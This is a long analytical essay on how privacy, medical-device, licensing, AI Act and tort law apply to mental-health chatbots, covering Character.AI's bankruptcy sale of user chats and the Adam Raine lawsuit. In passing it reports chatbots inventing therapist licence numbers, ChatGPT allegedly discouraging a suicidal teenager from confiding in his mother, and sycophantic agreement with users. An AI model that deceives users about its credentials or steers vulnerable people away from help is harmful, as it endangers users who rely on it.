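It is hard to say whether a chatbot counts as a personal health record. The 2024 definitions cover websites and apps with tools for tracking mental health, so a therapy app that combines a user's mood entries with data from a sleep tracker probably qualifies. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, probably qualifies too, because users can connect their medical records to it. The status of ordinary ChatGPT or a Character.AI therapist is much less clear, because neither company offers them as a place to keep health information.

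State law fills part of the gap, since every state requires businesses to report some data breaches. Many of these laws cover only details such as Social Security and bank account numbers, but California's also covers information about a named person's mental condition. The article is therefore wrong to say that there are no notification requirements. Its weaker claim that breaches of chatbot data "may go undisclosed" is fair, particularly for a leak of intimate chats that contain no names or medical details.

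The FTC also counts a company's own unauthorised sharing as a breach. In the first case under the rule, in February 2023, the prescription-discount service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million for failing to tell users that it had shared their health information with Facebook, Google and others. A few months later the FTC brought a similar case against Premom, an ovulation-tracking app.

The case most like Character.AI's false promises is the FTC's against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, which was brought under the general ban on deceptive practices rather than the breach rule. BetterHelp had promised to keep its customers' health information private, but according to the FTC it gave Facebook, Snapchat and other companies data about people seeking therapy. In 2023 it agreed to pay $7.8 million. BetterHelp's staff wrote its promises, whereas Character.AI's came from a model playing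 a character, so it is less obvious that the company made them. The BetterHelp case also supports the article's complaint that enforcement is slow, since customers who had paid for counselling between 2017 and 2020 did not begin receiving refunds until 2024.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, covers the use and sale of health data rather than breaches. It applies to information that identifies a person's mental-health status, whoever holds it. A company needs consent to collect more than its service requires, separate consent to share the information, and a signed authorisation to sell it. People can sue if a company breaks these rules. But the act doesn't count the transfer of data in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale, as long as the transfer complies with the rest of the act.

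### What companies do with the chats

Companies can use people's conversations to train new models. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a Stanford study, examined the privacy policies of six leading American developers. As Hengesbach and Winters note, it found that all six trained their models on users' chats, and only some let users opt out.

OpenAI trains on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns this off. It says it removes deleted chats within 30 days, except for data it must keep for legal reasons or has already separated from the account. A chat stays stored after the user turns off training, and deleting it does not undo any training OpenAI has already done on it.

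Privacy terms also depend on the app. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* covers ChatGPT but excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers who build on its models. Someone who talks to another company's companion app may therefore be using an OpenAI model under different terms.

Character.AI offered users less control. According to Terms.Law (2026), which used software to assess the policy that took effect on 1 July 2026, the company could train on chats and gave users no general right to opt out, though regional law gave some users that right. Character.AI could also keep running a character that a user had created and shared with others after that user deleted their account.

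The article is out of date about OpenAI's advertising and misleading about Meta's. It describes ads in ChatGPT as a plan, but OpenAI began testing them in the United States in February 2026, on the free version and its cheapest subscription. OpenAI said it would choose ads partly by the topic of the conversation, would not show advertisers the chats, and would keep ads away from mental-health topics and from users it believed to be under 18. Advertisers could still infer some topics from clicks. For example, someone who clicks on an ad shown only in conversations about divorce has probably been discussing divorce.

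Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot to choose the ads they see. When it announced the change, Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation for advertising. Captain Compliance writes that Meta uses discussions of depression, suicidal thoughts and medication in this way, but doesn't mention the exclusion. Excluding health conversations depends on Meta's software recognising them, and outsiders can't easily check how it classifies a message like "I haven't slept since she left", which could count as health, relationships or neither.

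Users can also make their chats public by accident. In 2025 OpenAI let users choose to make shared conversations findable through search engines, but it soon withdrew the option because people were revealing things they didn't mean to.

### Chats in court

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Theo Von that people, especially young ones, were using ChatGPT as a therapist. He said that legal privilege covers conversations with a doctor, lawyer or therapist, but not those with ChatGPT. If a user became involved in a lawsuit, OpenAI could have to hand over their chats, which he called "very screwed up".

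OpenAI was already under a court order at the time to preserve ChatGPT's output, even if users deleted it. A federal magistrate judge in New York had issued the order in May 2025, in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against the company. Someone who deleted a conversation about their marriage therefore could not rely on OpenAI to erase it. The duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025.

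In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from a sample of 20 million conversations and give the sample to the plaintiffs. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. None of the users was a party to the lawsuit. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contain suicidal thoughts. If the same share of these conversations did, that would be about 10,000 conversations.

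Removing names from chats does not fully protect users. Captain Compliance warns that writing style and personal details can reveal who wrote an anonymous chat. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes the same point in Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, especially about detailed chats that span several months. In the copyright case, the court's restrictions on who could see the sample probably protected users more than the removal of names did.

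Altman had an interest in his proposal, since OpenAI was fighting to keep its users' chats from the plaintiffs. But the problem he described is real, and a privilege like the one for psychotherapy would belong to the user rather than to OpenAI. Such a privilege probably wouldn't have kept Adam Raine's chats out of his parents' lawsuit, because California's psychotherapy privilege doesn't apply when a patient's family sues over the patient's death and the patient's mental condition is at issue.

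### The sale of Character.AI

Captain Compliance warned that if another company acquired Character.AI, users' "therapy conversations" would be sold as assets. The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license all or most of what it owned, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

American bankruptcy law gives users some protection. If a company had a policy against transferring personal information on the day it filed for bankruptcy, it can sell that information only if the sale follows the policy or the court approves it. The court can give approval only after an independent privacy ombudsman has been involved, and it must find that nobody has shown the sale would break another law. Much therefore depended on Character.AI's policy, which told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration"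 but also allowed a transfer if the company itself was sold. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI argued this permitted the sale.

The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". It noted that Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer, and wanted to know what the company had told users about a sale in earlier versions. It also quoted one of the promises of confidentiality from the consumer groups' test. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the states quoted another. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, but the case had one by 18 November.

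By then Character.AI had chosen an opening bidder for its consumer service, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had been set up in Delaware a day earlier. The signed contract required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character.AI's assurances about privacy and consent would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about what would follow. Character.AI also tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. According to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge accepted the opening bid only once the company agreed to name the backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors.

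In late November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a planned auction of Character.AI users' chats. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General, gives their reasons. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some chats were with therapist characters and dealt with self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and each was linked to the user's profile and internet address. The buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could have resold the data. The states asked the court to reject these terms and keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

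Smirks and Pangs won the auction on better terms, which Character.AI set out in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026):

| | Contract of 16 November | Result announced on 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million in cash, plus some liabilities | Over $32 million in cash and other consideration |
| Adults' accounts and chats | Transferred | Transferred |
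| Accounts and data of users under 18 | Included, according to the states | Excluded |
| Buyer's privacy commitments after the sale | None | A stated commitment to "high safety and privacy standards" |

Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Both deals still need the court's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026.

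The article's warning was largely correct, since adults' chats are due to pass to a new owner without anyone asking those adults again. Character.AI objects that this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the new owner will run the service and users will keep their chat histories. That is a fair distinction, and many users would be upset to lose their characters. The price also suggests that the chats alone are worth little, since $32 million is less than two dollars for each adult American account and also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. But the new owner could later decide that the chats are worth more to advertisers, a risk that the Consumer Federation of America warned the court about, according to Rijo (2026), in *What the therapist bot heard*.

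Saubestre told Smalley that a buyer would have to follow the old privacy policy unless users agreed to a change. The states read the November contract as not requiring this. The judge could settle the question by writing the requirement into the order approving the sale, which would protect users far better than a statement on the company's blog.

Excluding minors is a concession, but it may not protect many of the people it is meant to. Some teenagers gave a false age when they signed up, and others have since turned 18. Anyone who was 17 when Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025 is now an adult, and the chats they had as minors could be transferred if the company goes by current age. The states had asked for protection of any chat a user wrote while under 18.

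The sale also includes Character.AI's models, which the company trained on users' interactions. Jones argues that deleting children's chats would not remove what the models learned from them, and that some personal information might be recoverable. He wants the court to delay the sale until it knows how the company built the models. There is precedent for deleting models as well as data. In 2022 the FTC made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built with data that its Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13. Deleting Character.AI's models could leave the buyer with little to run. However, the company told the buyer it had records of where each model's training data came from, and those records might allow a narrower remedy.

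### Agreeing to the terms

A company can answer most complaints about its data practices by pointing out that users agreed to them. Captain Compliance calls this "consent theater". It notes that Character.AI's policy ran to more than 6,000 words, which would take most people about 25 minutes to read. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* cites research that people rarely read such policies, often misunderstand them, and would need hundreds of hours to read all those that apply to them.

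The article adds that a person desperate for help cannot weigh up privacy properly. That is true of some people, but distress does not generally make someone unable to consent. Depressed patients agree to treatment every day, usually after a therapist has explained in a few sentences what stays private and what doesn't, and answered their questions. Chatbot companies could explain the main points just as briefly, so the way they ask for consent is at least as much of a problem as the user's distress.

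The timing of consent is a bigger problem. By his parents' account, Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework, so any consent he gave, or his parents gave as OpenAI's terms required, was for that use. A therapist would explain the limits of confidentiality before a patient disclosed anything serious. ChatGPT's users accept the terms when they open an account, and nothing requires OpenAI to ask again when the conversation turns to their mental health. Saubestre makes a similar argument about bankruptcy. Users accept a privacy policy long before anyone considers a sale, so she thinks they should have to opt in before their data go to a buyer.

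### When someone should be told

Greater privacy can conflict with safety. The Raines, for example, complained that nobody alerted them. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy, though it might refer threats against other people. A few weeks later Altman said that if a user under 18 was thinking about suicide, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

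It makes sense to treat teenagers differently, but therapists do not report everything to parents. In California, a 16-year-old can consent to counselling without a parent if the therapist thinks they are mature enough. The therapist must then involve the parents unless the therapist decides, after talking to the teenager, that this would be inappropriate. A therapist can ask whether a parent is the best person to help or the cause of the trouble, while a company's reviewer usually has only the text of a chat.

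Alerts can also discourage people from confiding at all. Therapists reduce this problem by explaining the exceptions to confidentiality at the start. But if a chatbot promises total secrecy while software checks the conversation for danger, a user who finds out may not confide in anyone next time.

Companies that monitor users for danger also create sensitive records. Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged, and the states found those scores among the data for sale. A company must identify a child as at risk before it can alert a parent, but it doesn't need to keep that label indefinitely or sell it.

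## What American and European law requires

Privacy law limits what a company may do with a conversation, but it does not cover whether the chatbot gave a depressed user good advice. Other laws bear on the advice, and which ones apply depends on how they classify the chatbot. If it is a medical device, its maker may have to produce clinical evidence before selling it. If it is a professional service, the company may need a licensed person to provide it. If it is an ordinary consumer product, its maker mostly faces rules on disclosure, children and, increasingly, suicide.

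Captain Compliance accurately calls American regulation a "patchwork", though it considers that word charitable and vacuum the less charitable one. Its claim that neither the United States nor the European Union has crisis-intervention mandates was already false when the article was online in August 2026. Only some chatbots that their makers present as treatment are high risk under the EU's AI Act, though the article says therapy chatbots are "likely" to be.

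### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software whose maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) applies this test to psychiatric conditions. Because intended use means the purpose a maker claims for a product, an app sold to treat major depression is a device, while one sold to help people relax generally is not, even if both run on the same language model.

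In practice, companies stay outside FDA oversight by positioning their chatbots as companions, as Captain Compliance says, but the law gives the agency more room than the article suggests. Under its regulations, FDA can also infer intent from circumstances, such as a maker knowing that people use its product for a purpose the maker does not advertise. OpenAI knows roughly how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT, and clinicians have helped it improve the replies. FDA could try to argue from this that ChatGPT is a medical device. A court might disagree, since preparing a product for distressed users differs from offering to treat them.

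FDA has shown little interest in making that argument. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The discussion therefore left out the kind of product Adam Raine used.

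Two speakers at the meeting disagreed about whether a product's intended use should determine if it counts as a medical device. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, called the distinction between wellness tools and mental-health devices flawed, because a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, defended the distinction. His company sells Ash, an app for stress and relationship problems, and he argued that existing rules already deal with the main risks of such products. Zuckerman's description fits what Raine's parents allege, a progression from homework to suicidal thoughts. But people in crisis also use search engines and diaries, so her argument needs some limit to avoid classing those as medical devices too.

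Therapeutic AI products that count as devices must meet a minimum standard of clinical evidence, contrary to the article's claim that none exists. FDA official Pamela Scott told the committee that existing rules for non-AI digital therapies used alongside ordinary care require software validation, hazard analysis and well-controlled clinical trials. With generative AI, she said, the agency also has to consider what to compare the chatbot with, whether participants can be kept from knowing which treatment they got, and how long a trial must run to show a meaningful benefit. The Therabot trial, with its waiting list and four weeks of treatment, would raise all these questions.

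FDA has not yet authorised a mental-health chatbot. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental-health condition. FDA does authorise narrower software. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription program for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. The program does not hold conversations.

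On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices of all kinds (FDA, 2026), although Moen, who writes for an app maker, says that nothing public followed the November meeting. The paper asks for comments on how to assess the devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) highlights one of its ideas, which is to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring later. This might suit a product whose answers vary and whose model changes every few months. With a therapy chatbot, however, some dangers would be discovered only after patients had started using it, and monitoring works only if somebody recognises and reports the harm.

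The FDA's discussion paper changed no rules. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments were due by 19 October, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency received hundreds.

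The current rules put makers of purpose-built therapy chatbots at a disadvantage. Woebot, which researchers had tested in trials, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, partly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Companies that make no medical claims avoid those costs, and their general assistants stayed on the market without being authorised as treatment.

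### Medical devices in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar test. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease. The label, instructions, advertising and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation determine that purpose. Under the regulation's preamble, general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in health care, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

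According to the article, the EU takes a broader view of medical devices than the United States. The European definition lists more purposes, including prediction and prognosis. But it relies more on the manufacturer's statements to determine a product's intended purpose, so a general assistant that makes no medical claims may be even harder to regulate as a device in Europe.

American and European law differ once a chatbot counts as a device. European law sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves, but the higher classes need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the evidence. Official guidance puts software in class IIa if a specialist uses its results to choose a course of cognitive therapy. Software that treats depression and adapts the treatment to diagnostic feedback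 goes in class III, the same class as pacemakers. Under that guidance, a chatbot that gave its user a weekly depression questionnaire and changed the therapy according to the score could face the strictest rules.

### Therapy as a licensed service

American states license psychologists, counsellors and clinical social workers. A licence normally requires a degree, supervised practice and an examination, and a board can revoke it. Several states have now extended their licensing laws, which were written for people, to software.

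Illinois went furthest, with a law that took effect in August 2025. It bars anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, to help with record-keeping when sessions are recorded or transcribed. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients as a therapist would or produce treatment plans without their review. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

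An opinion piece on the technology site Pirate Wires describes the Illinois law as a ban on all AI therapy. That is roughly right for companies that want to sell such therapy, but the law does not obviously cover someone who talks to ChatGPT about their depression, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as therapy. The piece argues more persuasively that a general assistant is far more likely to simply affirm the user than a chatbot built for mental health, yet critics treat the two alike. The Illinois law is stricter on chatbots built for mental health. Slingshot AI stopped offering its chatbot Ash in the state, while ChatGPT remained available.

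That may leave people in Illinois worse off if purpose-built products are safer, but there is little evidence on whether they are. The law does protect patients from clinics that replace counsellors with software without telling them, which is a real risk but has little to do with ChatGPT.

A 2025 Nevada law forbids companies to claim that an AI system can provide professional mental-health care, with fines of up to $15,000. A Utah law from the same year permits mental-health chatbots but requires companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and forbids them to sell what the user types. Companies gain some legal protection if they file a safety policy written with clinicians. Utah's law applies if a reasonable person would believe that the chatbot can provide therapy, whatever the company claims. A therapist character on a companion service could meet that test even if a notice beneath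 it says that everything is fiction.

Some chatbots also claim to hold licences. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* found that user-made characters on Instagram invented licence numbers, practices and qualifications when asked for their credentials. Two university researchers told the FDA's advisory committee that many chatbots do the same. Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has prohibited AI systems from implying, in their advertising or in how they work, that a licensed health professional is providing care. This ban is easier to enforce than a rule against bad therapy, because a licensing board can check whether a licence number is real.

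The EU has no equivalent of the Illinois law. Each member state decides who may practise as a psychotherapist, so a chatbot could face different rules in Germany and Spain.

### Crisis duties for consumer chatbots

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). This definition extends well beyond products designed as friends or partners, but it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT probably falls within it, because it remembers its users and discusses their troubles.

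The company may not let such a chatbot talk to anyone unless it maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of it. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell them that they are talking to AI;
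- remind them of this, and to take a break, at least every three hours;
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York has had a similar rule since November 2025. It requires companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, and to remind users every three hours that the companion is not human. New York's definition of a companion is narrower, covering systems designed to simulate a human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. ChatGPT might not meet all three conditions. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that also require crisis protocols and take effect on 1 January 2027.

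Two of the largest American states had crisis mandates before the consumer groups published the tests on which the article relies, but these mandates require much less than the article recommends. Neither California's SB 243 nor New York's law requires a human to join the conversation or anyone to check on the user the next day. By the lowest count, ChatGPT warned Raine 74 times, so a duty to refer users to help would not by itself have changed much in his case. The duty to prevent suicidal content is more demanding, but SB 243 does not specify how often the protocol must succeed.

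From July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. A high number could mean that a company's software is good at detecting risk, that many of its users are suicidal, or that the software often shows the hotline to users who are not at risk. The reports would be more informative if companies also had to estimate how many suicidal users they missed.

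### Adam's Law

After suing OpenAI, Raine's parents campaigned for stricter rules on children's use of chatbots, first in Washington and then in California. In October 2025, hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a tougher bill. That bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

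In 2026 California legislators considered two bills with the same title, SB 1119 in the Senate and AB 2023 in the Assembly. AB 2023 went to the inactive file on 30 August at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 1119, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026). SB 1119 then passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, in which Matthew and Maria Raine call it "a serious and much needed step forward". Newsom signed the bill, officially named Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026.

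Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. They use SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot and apply to companies that allow children to use one. A company must find out a user's age through a signal from the app store or operating system, or else give every user the main protections for children. Several provisions correspond closely to what the Raines allege:

| What Raine's parents allege | What Adam's Law will require, by the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) |
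|---|---|
| Their son spent nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT | Default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change |
| ChatGPT's memory stored the words "primary lifeline" | Memory between conversations off by default, or effective guardrails on it for users aged 16 and 17 |
| ChatGPT called it wise not to open up to his mother | Reasonable measures to stop a chatbot discouraging a child from raising safety concerns with a suitable adult |
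| OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages and nobody told the family | In a credible and imminent threat, an alert to a linked parent or a direct connection to a helpline |

The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering children excessively, claiming to be conscious or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. Companies must try to stop a chatbot from diagnosing or treating a child's mental health unless it is designed for that and regulated by FDA and under HIPAA. No generative AI chatbot currently qualifies, because FDA has not authorised any generative AI product for a mental-health condition. These rules apply only to children, but they are much closer to a clinical standard than anything the article acknowledges.

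The default limits are probably the most useful part because, unlike OpenAI's existing parental controls, they apply even if a parent does nothing. They would have roughly halved the time Raine allegedly spent on the service each day, though a teenager could switch to another company's chatbot after two hours.

California's duty to alert parents is weaker than some reports suggest. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the law lets the company choose between telling a linked parent and giving the child a quick way to reach a helpline. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that the company will have to alert parents. The company may not tell the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, which makes sense for a teenager with a violent father.

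A separate provision requires a company to notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant chats for at least three years when it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". This wording could cover any child who tells the chatbot about a suicide attempt, as Raine allegedly did four times, or only a child whose conversations led to the attempt. The provision also leaves unclear whether a company "knows" something that a user has told only its software. A court may have to decide both points.

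Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue under the main safety provisions. Companies must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. Independent audits begin later, by 2029 for products already available. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

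Earlier versions of the bill (CalMatters, 2026) expressly allowed punitive damages and imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors. The final text mentions neither, which may help explain why OpenAI supported it. Another reason, according to Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026), is that companies that pay for safety controls prefer their competitors to face the same requirements. She also expects some groups to challenge stricter AI laws as violations of free speech.

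The law seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors, and nothing in the text delays the deletion, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement duties start on 1 July. Between those dates, neither law would require a companion chatbot to remind a 14-year-old to take a break. The suicide protocol, which protects users of every age, stays in force throughout.

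### Bills in Congress

No federal statute sets comparable rules for chatbots. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further than California by banning AI companions for minors. It would also require companies to verify users' ages and have chatbots state regularly that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Two other bills concerning children, the CHATBOT and SAFE KIDS bills, are also pending. All three will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

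It is therefore fair to call federal law a "vacuum" on how a chatbot should treat an adult with depression, provided its maker claims no medical purpose. But a company can already be sued in California for lacking a suicide protocol and fined in Illinois for offering AI therapy.

### Whether a therapy chatbot is high risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has few requirements for most AI systems and many for those it classifies as high risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document and test the system, allow for human oversight and register some kinds of system in a public database. Under Article 6, a system can be high risk in either of two ways:

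1. It is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess it.
2. It has one of the uses listed in Annex III.

Annex I of the EU AI Act lists the Medical Device Regulation. A chatbot that its maker sells as a treatment for depression is therefore high risk if its device class requires assessment by a notified body, as class IIa and above do. A chatbot that is not a medical device cannot be high risk on this basis.

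Annex III of the EU AI Act covers areas such as policing, education, employment and access to essential services. Its entries on health concern eligibility for public health care, the pricing of health insurance, and emergency calls and triage. It does not list therapy or companionship. The closest entry is emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A chatbot designed to detect sadness in a user's voice could therefore be covered, but one that infers sadness from typed messages is not.

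Captain Compliance argues that therapy chatbots are likely to be high risk because they affect health and safety, process sensitive data, make decisions about access to essential services and target vulnerable people. Most of these are good reasons for a legislature to add therapy chatbots to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, but they are not the legal test. The reason about essential services resembles an entry in Annex III, but a chatbot that discusses someone's depression does not decide whether they can see a doctor. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the areas it already covers, so the Commission could not easily add companionship without new legislation.

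The high-risk rules do not yet apply, even to chatbots that qualify. The Act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The later date would apply to a therapy chatbot that is a medical device.

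Two other parts of the Act currently matter more for general assistants and companions. The first, Article 5, has since February 2025 banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapy chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

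A commentary in the Oman Observer argues that the ban on manipulative AI misses the subtler problem of models that agree too readily. That is probably true of most sycophantic replies, because they flatter all users without exploiting anyone in particular. But the ban applies whether manipulation is a system's aim or only its effect, so a company could break it without meaning to. A companion chatbot that repeatedly persuaded a lonely 14-year-old to stay away from friends might break the ban. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited the child's age and changed what the child did, which would be difficult without the full conversations.

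Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The rule does little to help someone like Raine, who presumably knew he was talking to AI.

### European rules on health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives stronger protection to data about a person's physical or mental health, which a company may not process unless an exception applies. "I have been depressed since March" is health data, whether the person types it to a psychiatrist or to ChatGPT. For a consumer chatbot, the most plausible exception is the user's explicit consent, which the user can withdraw at any time. Ticking a box to accept the general terms is unlikely to be enough.

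As the article says, a company that processes health data on a large scale must also assess the risks in advance. The article is less convincing about the "right to explanation", because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan, and a chatbot's advice to go for a walk does not normally have such effects.

Italy's data-protection authority has enforced these rules against a companion chatbot. In 2025 it fined the maker of Replika €5 million, partly because the company had no proper legal basis for processing users' data and no effective way to check their ages. The fine came over two years after the authority first ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

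### One depressed user under each law

Suppose a 30-year-old woman who has been diagnosed with depression cannot afford a therapist and talks to a general-purpose chatbot for an hour every night. The company does not sell it for this purpose. The table compares her position with what it would be if the company advertised the same chatbot as a treatment for depression.

| Law | Sold as a general assistant | Sold as a treatment for depression |
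|---|---|---|
| US device law | Probably not a device | A device that needs FDA authorisation |
| Illinois therapy law | Probably not covered | Forbidden unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy |
| California's SB 243 | Suicide protocol and crisis referrals | The same |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Not a device | A device, probably in class IIa or higher |
| EU AI Act | Disclosure that it is AI, and the ban on exploiting vulnerability | The same, plus the high-risk rules from August 2028 |
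| GDPR | Explicit consent or another exception for health data | The same |

Her conversations could be identical in both columns, but the advertising differs, and the company that makes no promises has far fewer duties. That is a reasonable way to regulate a drug or a pacemaker, which people seldom use without being told what it is for, but it works badly for a product that can talk about anything, because the woman decides for herself that it is her treatment.

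If she were 16 and in California, Adam's Law would give her time limits and other protections from July 2027. As an adult, she gets a crisis referral if she mentions suicide and, in Europe, more control over her data. If she never mentions suicide, nothing in the middle column requires anyone to find out whether talking to the chatbot every night helps or worsens her depression.

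## Who is responsible when a user dies

If that woman died by suicide, her family could sue the company even if it had followed every rule in the table. American courts have long awarded damages for harm caused by carelessness or defective products, and the Raine suit relies mainly on those older rules. It raises three separate questions:

- Did the chatbot contribute to the death?
- Was its maker at fault?
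- Does the law make the maker pay?

A company may have been careless with a user who would have died anyway. It may also owe damages for a defective product despite having taken care, or owe nothing for its carelessness because a statute protects it.

### Whether ChatGPT contributed

Courts usually start with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Adam Raine's parents have to persuade a jury that he would probably have lived if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT more safely, for example by making it end conversations about suicide or alert his family. They do not have to prove that he would have lived if ChatGPT had never existed. The case for the alert is probably easier to make, because it would have reached two parents who, by their account, did not know he was in danger. A teenager whose chatbot ended the conversation might have gone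 to another website.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that each would have destroyed alone, neither counts as a cause under the test. California juries are therefore asked whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor, meaning that a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. It does not have to be the only cause. But the state's standard jury instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the test helps families less than it might seem to.

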